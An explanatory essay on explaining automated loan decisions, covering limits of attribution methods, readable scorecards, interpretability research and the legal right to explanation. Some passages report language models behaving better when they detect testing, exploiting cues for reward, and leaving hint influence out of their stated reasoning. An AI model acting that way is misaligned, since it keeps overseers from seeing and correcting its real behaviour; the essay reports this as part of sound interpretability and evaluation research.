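These results concern only what a recipient can rule out with certainty, and Günther and colleagues leave a version based on probabilities to later work. A network trained on real loans may be very unlikely to have the contorted shape that the proofs exploit. On the other hand, "informative" is a low standard. A tree of depth 30 can have a billion groups, and the proof for SHAP relies on a sample larger than the number of groups, so the information may be worth little in practice. Günther and colleagues call the condition necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation. The theorem does establish that the lender has to show its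 model is simple or stable enough before an applicant can safely reason from the explanation. If a tree is shallow enough to make this easy, the applicant may also be able to read the tree herself.

### Earlier tests of the methods

Researchers had found problems with individual methods long before this theorem. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) asked whether saliency maps depend on the model at all. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and compared the maps before and after. In the other, they shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of the false labels. A method that explains what a network has learned should produce very different maps after either change.

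Plain gradients and GradCAM, which uses the gradients at a late layer of the network, passed the weight-randomisation test. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, failed, and its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any training. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. Randomising the weights scrambled the signs of its attributions, but a bird in the photograph remained visible in the map, so a person judging by eye could have mistaken the map for a genuine explanation.

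*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the weight test depend on the images and the task. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the test in 2018, also passed when the tasks were designed so that the relevant object was known, such as labelling pictures of two objects where only one determined the label. The 2018 failure therefore does not settle whether the method works, but the warning about judging maps by eye still applies.

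In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies about using several explanation methods at once. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One described a loan refusal that a bankruptcy had made more likely according to one method and less likely according to another.

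Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, on data about criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. For a network that sorted news articles, most pairs of methods agreed on the rank of fewer than one in ten of the top words. For photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when they scored patches of the image (a rank correlation of 0.90), but integrated gradients and smoothed gradients were almost uncorrelated when they scored single pixels. On the defendant and loan data, the methods disagreed at least as much about a neural network as about logistic regression.

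Explanation methods can disagree even when none has miscalculated. LIME and SHAP give different figures for the applicant with a job and debts because LIME measures slopes near her case, while SHAP divides up the gap between her prediction and the average. Users rarely choose between methods based on such differences. When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on, 86 per cent of the responses reflected an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or no idea how to decide. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different methods agree about them. That would spare users the choice, but agreement alone would not show that the explanations are faithful to the model.

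Even a single explanation method can rank the inputs differently after the lender retrains its model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when inputs are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete. The argument builds on the Rashomon effect, in which equally accurate models rely on different inputs. If income and rent carry nearly the same information, one model may rely more on income and another more on rent. A ranking that stays the same for both models must either be wrong about one of them or leave income and rent unranked.

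Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, came closest to the result of Günther and colleagues. They considered methods whose attributions sum to the gap between the score and a baseline average, and which treat each input separately whenever the model simply adds up separate effects. SHAP and integrated gradients both qualify. Suppose someone uses an attribution to judge whether raising an input would raise or lower a nearby score. For any two such behaviours, Bilodeau and colleagues construct one model of each kind with exactly the same attribution, by adjusting the models' outputs far from the case. Across all the models in a rich enough class, which includes ordinary neural networks, a rule based on the attribution can therefore guarantee no better results than guessing:

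specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity and specificity are the guaranteed rates of correct answers for the two behaviours, and tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each. Capping how steeply the score can change does not remove this limit for SHAP, so a lender cannot assume that every restriction on its model will remove it.

That is again a worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one on credit approval. They tested whether each method could tell if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output responded to the input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that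 an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's outcome, and the theorem shows that this does not follow.

Their remedy is to decide on the exact question and test the model directly. In the two-model example, the lender can enter a debt-free applicant without a job and see whether the score is 30 or 60. Larger problems take more work. They estimate that it would take about 20,000 runs to check whether a model responds to small changes in ten inputs, with over 90 per cent sensitivity and no false alarms, provided that the output can change only at a limited rate. An engineer can do that easily, but a refused applicant usually has no access to the model.

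### Debugging and exploration

Defenders of these methods reply that an explanation can be useful even if it doesn't support firm conclusions. Günther and colleagues agree, and name debugging and exploratory data analysis as uses where an occasional misleading result may do little harm.

There is good evidence that explanations help people debug models. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 people ten of its predictions, two of them wrong. At first, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible clue. After they saw LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Another classifier, which sorted messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, was right on 94 per cent of held-out messages.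 LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. Its accuracy was 57 per cent on ordinary web pages about the two subjects.

Explanations work here because the engineer treats them as hypotheses to test. She can check the suspicion about snow by editing the photographs or retraining without them, and she loses only an afternoon if it is wrong. The earlier tests still limit this use, because a method whose maps do not depend on the network's weights cannot help her find faults in them, and an attribution of zero does not rule out that an input affected the output. An applicant is in a weaker position than the engineer because she usually cannot run the follow-up test. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, adds that disputing a LIME or SHAP output is not the same as disputing the model.

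An after-the-fact explanation can be incomplete without being wrong, though some critics reject all such explanations. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025), which argues for their value, reports the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's objection that a completely faithful explanation would be the model itself, so anything less must be wrong. But "You would have got the loan without your debts" describes only a tiny part of what either lending model computes, and it is exactly true of both.

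A further difficulty arises in exploratory science, where researchers use a model to learn about the world. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) points out that researchers commonly check whether the model's predictions match the outcomes and whether the explanation matches the model. Neither check shows that the model works the way the phenomenon does. If every wolf in a collection of photographs stood in snow, the classifier would predict well and LIME would faithfully highlight the snow, but researchers would not learn what makes an animal a wolf. Likewise, a lender that finds large SHAP values for missed payments has learned what its model relies on, but would need other evidence to explain why people default.

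## Readable models, reading networks from inside, and asking the model

An after-the-fact explanation can mislead because it is separate from the model it describes. A lender can avoid this problem by choosing a model simple enough for people to read. Researchers who want to keep a neural network can instead try to read its internal workings. A language model, a neural network trained to produce text, can also write out its reasoning before it answers.

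### Scorecards and additive models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use interpretable models, which are simple enough for a person to read the rule directly. Rudin objects that no explanation can be completely faithful to a black box, and that an explanation may reproduce a model's outputs while relying on different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to assess the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple formula to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so the formula could have fitted well even if COMPAS used only those two.

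Rudin also has practical objections. COMPAS does not account for the seriousness of the current charge, and judges who don't know this cannot correct for it. Staff also have to make more than 130 entries about each person. If they get 1 per cent wrong, and the errors are independent, 73 per cent of forms will contain at least one mistake.

For comparison, Rudin gives a scorecard that a program learned from data. It predicts whether someone leaving prison will be arrested within three years.

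| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| At least two prior arrests | +1 |
| At least five prior arrests | +1 |
| A prior arrest under a local ordinance | +1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | +1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

This is a logistic regression with whole-number weights, and the risks in the second table equal 1 / (1 + e^(1 − score)). A 22-year-old with three prior arrests, none of them under a local ordinance, scores 2 and has a predicted risk of 73 per cent. A 45-year-old with the same record scores 0 and has a predicted risk of 27 per cent. Both people can check how their scores were added up, and the younger one can see that age accounts for the whole difference and can object to that.

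One way to train such a model is to minimise

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of items

With λ = 0.01, the program keeps an item only if it cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. The search is hard because the points must be whole numbers, so the program cannot adjust them in small steps as in ordinary training. Rounding the weights of an ordinary logistic regression is easier but tends to be less accurate.

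An additive model is more flexible. It replaces each weight with a curve, so that an input's effect need not be a straight line:

s = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

A lender's additive model with b = −3 might use these values:

| Debts as a share of income | Added to s | Missed payments | Added to s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20% | 0 | None | 0 |
| 20% to under 40% | 0.4 | One | 0.2 |
| 40% to under 60% | 1.0 | Two | 1.2 |
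| 60% or more | 2.2 | Three or more | 1.5 |

The woman with debts of half her income and two missed payments has a total of −0.8, which gives a 31 per cent risk of default. With one missed payment, she would have had a total of −1.8 and a risk of 14 per cent, just under the lender's limit of 15 per cent. A second missed payment adds 1.0 to anyone's total, so the lender does not need SHAP or LIME to work out its share of the total.

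An additive model cannot make a missed payment count for more when debts are high. Engineers can allow this by adding a term for a pair of inputs, which they draw as a contour map, but twenty inputs form 190 pairs. Koike (2026) points out in *BAM* that the maps can also be too irregular to interpret or check against knowledge of the subject. Koike restricts each map to a single smooth hill. On six tabular datasets, the resulting models were about as accurate as additive models without pairs and came close to those with unrestricted pairs. They became more accurate with more hills, but people then had more to inspect, so even a model of a readable type can grow too large to read.

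### What readability costs in accuracy

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her evidence includes a list of three rules learned from records in Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS, a secret tool that courts use. But COMPAS is a weak test of the claim, because experts designed it without standard machine learning and Rudin thinks people could read it if its owner published it. The comparison is good evidence that courts do not need a secret tool, but it does not show that a model this simple can match a neural network.

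*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) provides better evidence on that question. It reviewed 143 papers that compared the two kinds of model on 430 tabular datasets and found that neither consistently performed better. Additive models were particularly competitive on smaller datasets.

*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that boosted trees, which add together many small decision trees, generally outperform neural networks on tabular data. *XNNTab* (2025) compared several kinds of model on seven datasets, using a score from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to every outcome being predicted. Logistic regression came within 0.04 of boosted trees on three datasets but fell far behind on the other four, at worst scoring 0.36 against 0.97. A single decision tree reached 0.93 on that dataset,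 but on another it scored 0.45 against 0.64 for boosted trees.

A lender therefore has to try several kinds of readable model on its own loans before it can say how much accuracy, if any, it would lose by using one. Rudin proposes making this a legal duty. The stronger version would forbid black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker version would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. Both would cost money because, as Rudin admits, interpretable models take more computation and expertise to build. The effort can also improve accuracy. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1 per cent. Being able to interpret the results made a bigger difference, because the team could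 then correct errors in the data and drop false assumptions about where it came from.

The case for readable models is weaker for images and language. Each of the lender's inputs means something on its own, but a pixel does not. A dog can appear anywhere in a photograph, so a fixed curve for one pixel does little to help recognise it. Likewise, the effect of the word "late" in a letter depends on whether "never" comes before it. A useful model has to build its own concepts from such inputs, and people then have to understand those concepts. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in vision, and suggests making models partly interpretable by having them reason from similar past cases. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, reports some progress on inherently interpretable models but no sign that they will become cheap enough for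 the most advanced systems.

### Finding features inside a network

Researchers who try to read a network from inside first have to find its concepts, which is difficult if the network stores them in overlapping patterns, as in superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to describe the activity of the first as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. If a is the list of activities in one layer, the autoencoder computes a longer list of features h and rebuilds the activities from it:

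h = max(0, Wa + c)

â = Dh + d

Training adjusts W, c, D and d to minimise

‖a − â‖² + λ Σ hᵢ

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activities. The second penalises active features, which pushes the autoencoder to use fewer of them to describe each case.

In the earlier example of two units that store three concepts, a recent house move on its own gives activities of −0.5 and 0.87. An autoencoder with three features could learn to rebuild this pair of numbers from a single feature. Training does not label that feature as a house move, so researchers have to infer its meaning from the borrowers who activate it most strongly, and they may get it wrong.

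The *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a series of interpretability papers from the AI company Anthropic, reports using sparse autoencoders to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer language model in 2023 and from Claude 3 Sonnet, a full-sized commercial model, in 2024. *XNNTab* applies the same technique to tabular data to make a small neural network readable. On all seven datasets, it matched, beat or came within 0.001 of an ordinary neural network's score.

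### Tracing one answer

In March 2025, Anthropic introduced circuit tracing, which goes beyond listing features to show how the network gets from one to the next on a single prompt. It relies on transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but learn to reproduce a layer's output from its input. Researchers replace the original layers with transcoders to get a stand-in network made of features. They then calculate how much each active feature contributes to later ones and graph the largest contributions.

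Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one test, the model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated features that push the model towards naming a capital. The Texas and capital-naming features then activated features that favour the answer "Austin". The model had identified the state as an intermediate step, although the prompt never mentioned Texas. The graph also had a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model had used a shortcut as well.

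The graph describes the stand-in, and the original network might have reached the same answer differently, so the researchers edited features in the original. When they suppressed the Texas features, the features favouring "Austin" became weaker. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". These results show that the Texas features helped produce the original answer. Engineers can use the same kind of edit to try to reduce bias in a language model.

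The researchers estimate that tracing gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, say circuit tracing can distinguish a model's real computation from a rationalisation, but that it takes a lot of labour and covers only individual examples.

### Why two laboratories changed their aims

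Google DeepMind and Anthropic have since moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in December 2025 that the progress of such work, including its own, had been disappointing. Sparse autoencoders still reconstructed network activity with significant errors, which showed "no signs of going away". Also, when researchers disable one part of a network, other parts compensate, so the experiment gives no clear result.

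The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and concluded that it should have tested them on practical tasks much sooner. It had predicted, for instance, that a classifier built from a few readable features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this turned out to be largely false. The autoencoders were more useful for discovering things that nobody had thought to look for.

One of the team's examples shows what researchers can do with partial understanding. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misconduct in Anthropic's tests, largely because it had become better at detecting when it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers found a pattern of internal activity linked to this detection and subtracted it, the model misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. The best version of the pattern came from comparing just two prompts, and sparse autoencoders could not improve on it. The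 team now favours starting with the simplest method and judging it by results, though it does not rule out that complete reverse-engineering could succeed with more time and investment.

Anthropic's reasons have more to do with urgency. Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that the team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how networks work, and now gives more weight to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Investigators need to find out why models have misbehaved, for example when models have attacked real computer systems. They can rely less on what models write, because newer models do more of their thinking without putting it into words.

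Some researchers have begun to doubt that networks are as tangled as the field had assumed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published in October 2026 by the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that the best-known evidence for superposition was misread. Preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B treated each unit's positive and negative activity as separate items. Roughly 90 per cent of these items had one main job, and only 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. Cammarata presents the argument as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how much weak activity the auditor includes.

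Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether single units are useful in practice. Units chosen for their apparent meaning generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using these units to change a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods. If these results hold up, researchers may be able to skip the autoencoder and its errors, but they would still have to work out how thousands of readable units combine to produce one decision.

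### Testing a model's written reasoning

Many language models now write a chain of thought, a series of steps in ordinary words, before they answer. A bank that used such a model to assess applications could send its chain of thought to a refused applicant, and this would look much more like a reason than a list of features does. But a model trained to write plausible text can give a plausible reason whether or not that reason affected the decision.

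The hint test is a way to check. A researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a cue added, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B. If the model's answer moves to B, the researcher reads the reasoning to see whether it admits the cue's influence. The faithfulness score is the share of moved answers for which it does:

faithfulness = (answers that moved, with the cue admitted) / (all answers that moved)

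A lender could run a similar test by changing the name on an application to one more common in another ethnic group. If the decision changes but the model's explanation mentions only debts, the explanation has left out a factor that affected the decision.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the test in 2025. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue in 25 per cent of the cases where the cue changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. After further training had taught a model to exploit cues for reward, it mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time. Young repeated the test on twelve models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of cue. The rate at which models mentioned the cue ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent, and depended more on a model's family and training method than on its size. Models were least likely to mention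 a cue that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer, at 35.5 per cent.

The scores also depend heavily on how researchers decide what counts as an admission. Young cites a companion study in which three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) puts the possible shift at up to 30 points. So it is hard to tell how much of the difference between the 2025 and 2026 results comes from the models.

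Which text the researchers read also matters, because these models produce separate reasoning before the answer that the user sees. In 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint, Young searched both the reasoning and the answer for words related to that hint.

| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In both texts | 32.4% |
| In the reasoning only | 55.4% |
| In the answer only | 0.5% |
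| In neither | 11.8% |

An applicant who saw only the final answer would usually miss the hint's influence. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, for example, followed the hint 819 times and never mentioned it in an answer. But a keyword search is a crude measure, because words on the list, such as "pattern" and "source", can appear in text that doesn't acknowledge an influence, and text can acknowledge one in other words. The professor's opinion was the most often acknowledged cue when Young counted keywords, but among the least often acknowledged when another language model judged the whole text.

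Jia and Mu used a different test, of whether the written steps constrain the answer at all. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, introduced a mistake into one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after it and made the model continue from there. If the answer depends on the text, the mistake should carry through to the answer. With Gemma-2-9B, a small model from Google, the mistake carried through in 3.9 per cent of cases on school mathematics, 22.3 per cent on general knowledge and 40.9 per cent on harder reasoning problems. These figures are not strictly comparable, because Jia and Mu altered numbers in the school problems and claims in the other two sets. But when they altered numbers in hard arithmetic problems, the mistake carried through in 64.5 per cent of cases.

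On easy problems, the model mostly reached the right answer whatever the written steps contained. This helps protect against mistakes, but it also means the steps did not determine the answer. A bank might find the reasoning least informative in routine cases, the ones it would most want to automate. Even when the steps do constrain the answer, they may not match the model's internal computation. Jia and Mu did not test for such a match, and they used only small models, so the percentages may not apply to the largest ones.

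Unfaithful reasoning can still help people monitor a system. Young cites work by Baker and colleagues arguing that a chain of thought may reveal dangerous behaviour even if it does not match the model's computation. A monitor can accept a signal that is often right, because other checks may catch what it misses, but an applicant needs the stated reason to be true in her own case.

### What a refused applicant could get today

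The lender could reliably give the woman such a reason now only by using a readable model. With the additive model above, it can tell her that her second missed payment raised her predicted risk from 14 to 31 per cent, and that the limit is 15. She can look for that payment in her bank records and dispute the missed payment if the lender is wrong. With the whole table, she can also work out what the model would decide if she cleared her debts or missed another payment, which she could not do from SHAP values.

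A lender with a large neural network cannot yet show her the steps by which the network reached its decision. Specialists often fail to explain satisfactorily how a model handles a single prompt, and the new programmes at Google DeepMind and Anthropic aim to make advanced AI safe rather than to explain decisions to the people they affect. The lender could easily send her a language model's written explanation, but it would first have to check each stated reason by changing the relevant fact in her file and running the model again.

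If an application includes letters and bank statements, the lender could use a language model to extract the facts and a scorecard to make the decision. Young describes a related method by Lyu and colleagues, in which a language model translates a question into a computer program, which then produces the answer. The calculation is sure to follow the program's steps, but the translation may be wrong. The equivalent error in a loan application would be a miscounted payment, which the applicant could find by comparing the lender's list of facts with her own records.

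## What an explanation is owed for, and whether it delivers

A readable model lets a lender tell a refused applicant that her second missed payment raised her predicted risk above the limit. Most arguments that the lender owes her a reason, even if the decision was right, start from what she could do with it. She could plan her next application, which researchers call recourse, or show that the refusal was a mistake and have it overturned, which they call contestability. Reasons might also help the lender's staff catch more of the model's errors. An explanation that serves one of these purposes can be useless for another.

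### Why a refused applicant might have a right to reasons

In *The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh (2022) treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do. Such a limit is justified if it protects a weighty and widespread interest from a real threat, nothing else would protect that interest equally well, and the burden it imposes is tolerable. For a right to explanation, the interest is "informed self-advocacy", a person's ability to represent her interests to those who decide about her and to navigate their rules. She needs to know the rules to follow them, to notice when someone has misapplied them, and to have a say in what they should be.

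This interest matters most in institutions that people cannot realistically avoid and in which others have authority over them. Punishment, for instance, is legitimate only if people had the chance to obey the law, and they don't have that chance if nobody will tell them what the law is. One of Vredenburgh's examples is a model that Washington, D.C., introduced in 2009 to identify low-performing teachers. Teachers who lost their jobs could not find anyone to explain why. The argument applies equally to decisions made without computers, such as those of a welfare office whose staff follow rules that claimants cannot understand.

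People can sometimes challenge a decision with only evidence of wrongdoing, so a sceptic could argue that they don't need explanations. Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint based only on the test score. Vredenburgh points out that most applicants do not have a lawyer for a father. Someone who learns that she was rejected for a job because of her credit score needs to know the employer's rule and the reasons for it before she can object. She probably won't know that the employer used the score to measure trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful measure.

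Vredenburgh thinks that people need to know what generally causes the outcome the institution cares about in order to plan. A counterfactual explanation does not provide this, because it concerns only the model's decision. Suppose a model favours people with few credit cards. Closing two cards might get an applicant the loan without making her more likely to repay it, whereas advice on what helps people repay would be useful to both her and the lender.

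Recourse and contestability can require opposite kinds of information. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, note that advice for next time must concern things a person can change, such as doing another internship. Evidence of discrimination usually concerns things she cannot change, such as her race. For the same application, it may be true both that one more internship would have got her an interview and that being white would have. An employer that tells her only about the internship hides her grounds for a complaint.

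According to MINT Research's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation*, the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that the public must be able to know how those who govern use their power, and to challenge it. Opaque systems may make that impossible. This reason for giving explanations does not depend on any one person's plans.

### The case for settling for accuracy

The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that proven accuracy should take priority over explanations in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and they still do not fully know why lithium steadies people's moods. They were right to prescribe both because experience and trials showed that the drugs worked. When knowledge of causes is incomplete, a convincing explanation is a poor guide to whether a treatment helps.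 Choosing a readable model over a more accurate one may therefore harm some patients. London proposed that regulators approve each system only for the tasks on which tests have shown it to be reliable.

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics of algorithms apply a double standard. Nobody can inspect the brain of a judge or a loan officer, and people are often wrong about why they made a decision. Society still accepts the reasons they give, which describe beliefs and aims rather than neurons. It would be inconsistent to demand a full account of a machine's inner workings when no human could give an equivalent account of their own.

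Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, go further and argue that no such right exists for most decisions and most kinds of explanation. Huang and Grote describe two worries behind this scepticism. The right may require more transparency than companies, public agencies or even good scientists now provide, and laypeople may lack the statistics and specialist knowledge to use the explanations they get. One alternative is to treat models like medicines and have independent institutions vouch for their safety.

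London's argument is strongest where someone can check the results, as a hospital usually can by seeing whether its patients recover. Unless a lender deliberately lends to some of the applicants it would have refused, it never finds out whether they would have repaid, so it cannot show how often its refusals are wrong. Good average accuracy also doesn't help an applicant whose file contains a mistake.

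Even in medicine, acting on an accurate prediction can be dangerous. A model from the 1990s predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This was true because hospitals gave the patients with asthma intensive care. A hospital that sent them home because of the prediction would have put their lives at risk. Researchers found the pattern because they could see it in a readable version of the model. London could answer that a trial of the system in use would also have revealed the problem, but the trial might have harmed patients first.

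The double-standard objection works against anyone who demands the machine equivalent of a neuron-level explanation, but not against Vredenburgh, whose right to explanation applies to offices and algorithms alike. If machines should meet the same standard as people, their decisions should come with ordinary reasons, which is already a substantial demand. When people give a reason, they also commit themselves to treating similar cases alike. A loan officer who refuses someone over two missed payments owes an explanation if she approves the next applicant with the same record. An after-the-fact explanation of a neural network creates no such expectation, since two models can share an explanation and still treat the next case differently.

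Cost is a harder problem. An explanation simple enough to understand may leave out what mattered, and one tailored to each person may be too expensive. Vredenburgh proposes that institutions give the general rule and the reasons for it, and pay for experts whom people can consult for free, like the caseworkers who help people through a welfare system. A general rule can be enough to expose an error. The Australian government checked people's benefits with a program that spread their yearly income evenly over the year, which led to false debt notices for people with seasonal work. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct the mistakes without a detailed account of their own case.

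But an institution can only publish a rule that it knows. For opaque models, Vredenburgh relies on techniques that build a simpler copy, and calls such explanations "both possible and cheap". This is too optimistic, because a simpler copy may match a network on most cases and misdescribe the one in dispute. Even if these techniques fail, her argument still applies where the stakes are high and a decision imposes a harm or withholds an entitlement. In those cases, the right to explanation prohibits procedures that leave people unable to understand how to meet the rules. She reads American law as treating credit as an entitlement. If that is correct, a lender should use a readable model, even if it is somewhat less accurate.

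### What the law gives her

Four laws show how far legislators have accepted the claim. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main privacy law.

| Law | When it applies | What a person can demand |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | A decision rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects | Meaningful information about the logic involved; usually also human intervention and a chance to give her view and contest the decision |
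| EU Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data | A clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, a chance to give her view, and a review |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | A deployer relies on a listed high-risk system for a decision with significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights | A clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
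| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | A lender refuses credit | The specific principal reasons |

Lawyers long disputed whether the GDPR contains a right to explanation. The word "explanation" appears only in its preamble, which is not binding, while Article 15 refers to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union largely settled the dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

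The case began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered the firm to explain the logic. The firm claimed a trade secret. It had told her that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it disclosed suggested that her credit was very good, although the operator had rejected her as a bad risk. An Austrian court found in 2019 that the firm had broken the GDPR, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the firm had already told her enough. CK sued again, and a Viennese court asked the Court of Justice what the firm owed her.

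The judges ruled on 27 February 2025 that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result. The firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. It cannot meet this duty by handing over a complex formula or by describing every step, because neither is concise and intelligible, and the complexity of the system does not excuse it from the duty. The judges added that the Austrian court could accept an account of how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

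A firm that claims a trade secret must show the information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The judges rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access when it would compromise a business secret.

The GDPR rights cover only decisions based solely on automated processing. A lender could try to avoid these rights by buying a score from an agency and having an employee sign the refusal. The same court had narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, by holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

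The Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026, sets a lower bar, because the assessment need only involve automated processing. But Górski (2026) observes in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that the content of the explanation remains vague. The "logic" could mean anything from the fact that the lender used AI to the full set of formulas. National courts had read similar words in the GDPR narrowly. An Amsterdam appeal court, for instance, required only the weights that factors carry across all cases, which would not tell an applicant what counted in her own.

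Article 86 of the AI Act adds little for borrowers, because it applies only where other EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation. It matters more where a person makes the final decision with the help of a high-risk system, for example in hiring or welfare, since the GDPR may not cover such cases. Under the act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and the main duties for those systems, to as late as December 2027. The proposal did not change the date for Article 86, which made it unclear how the right would work before the classification rules it depends on took effect.

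American lenders must give the principal reasons for refusing credit, usually no more than four, and may not simply say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. A typical reason is that the applicant's card balances are too high compared with their credit limits. Lenders that use a scorecard can comply easily, but those that use a neural network have to choose the reasons with a feature attribution method, and different methods often identify different inputs as the most important.

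### What she needs to overturn a refusal

The Court of Justice said the main purpose of the explanation is to enable people to give their view and contest the decision. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, examine whether standard explanations can do this. They ask what evidence would oblige a lender, by its own standards, to reverse a refusal. Suppose the lender wants to lend to people who will repay, and refuses anyone whose risk of default is above 15 per cent. An applicant might show that she would have repaid, or that the true risk for someone with her inputs is below 15 per cent and the model misjudged it. Objections to the lender's aims or its cut-off are a separate matter.

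Freiesleben and colleagues prove that common explanations establish neither, even for an applicant with sound intuitions about lending. In the small network described earlier, a second missed payment lowers the predicted risk of a borrower whose debts are a quarter of his income. If the lender refuses such a borrower after two missed payments, LIME, which fits a simple formula to nearby cases, could show him that the second missed payment counted in his favour. He would be right to find this absurd, but it proves only that the model is wrong somewhere near his case. The model may be right about him and overstate the risk of people with one missed payment.

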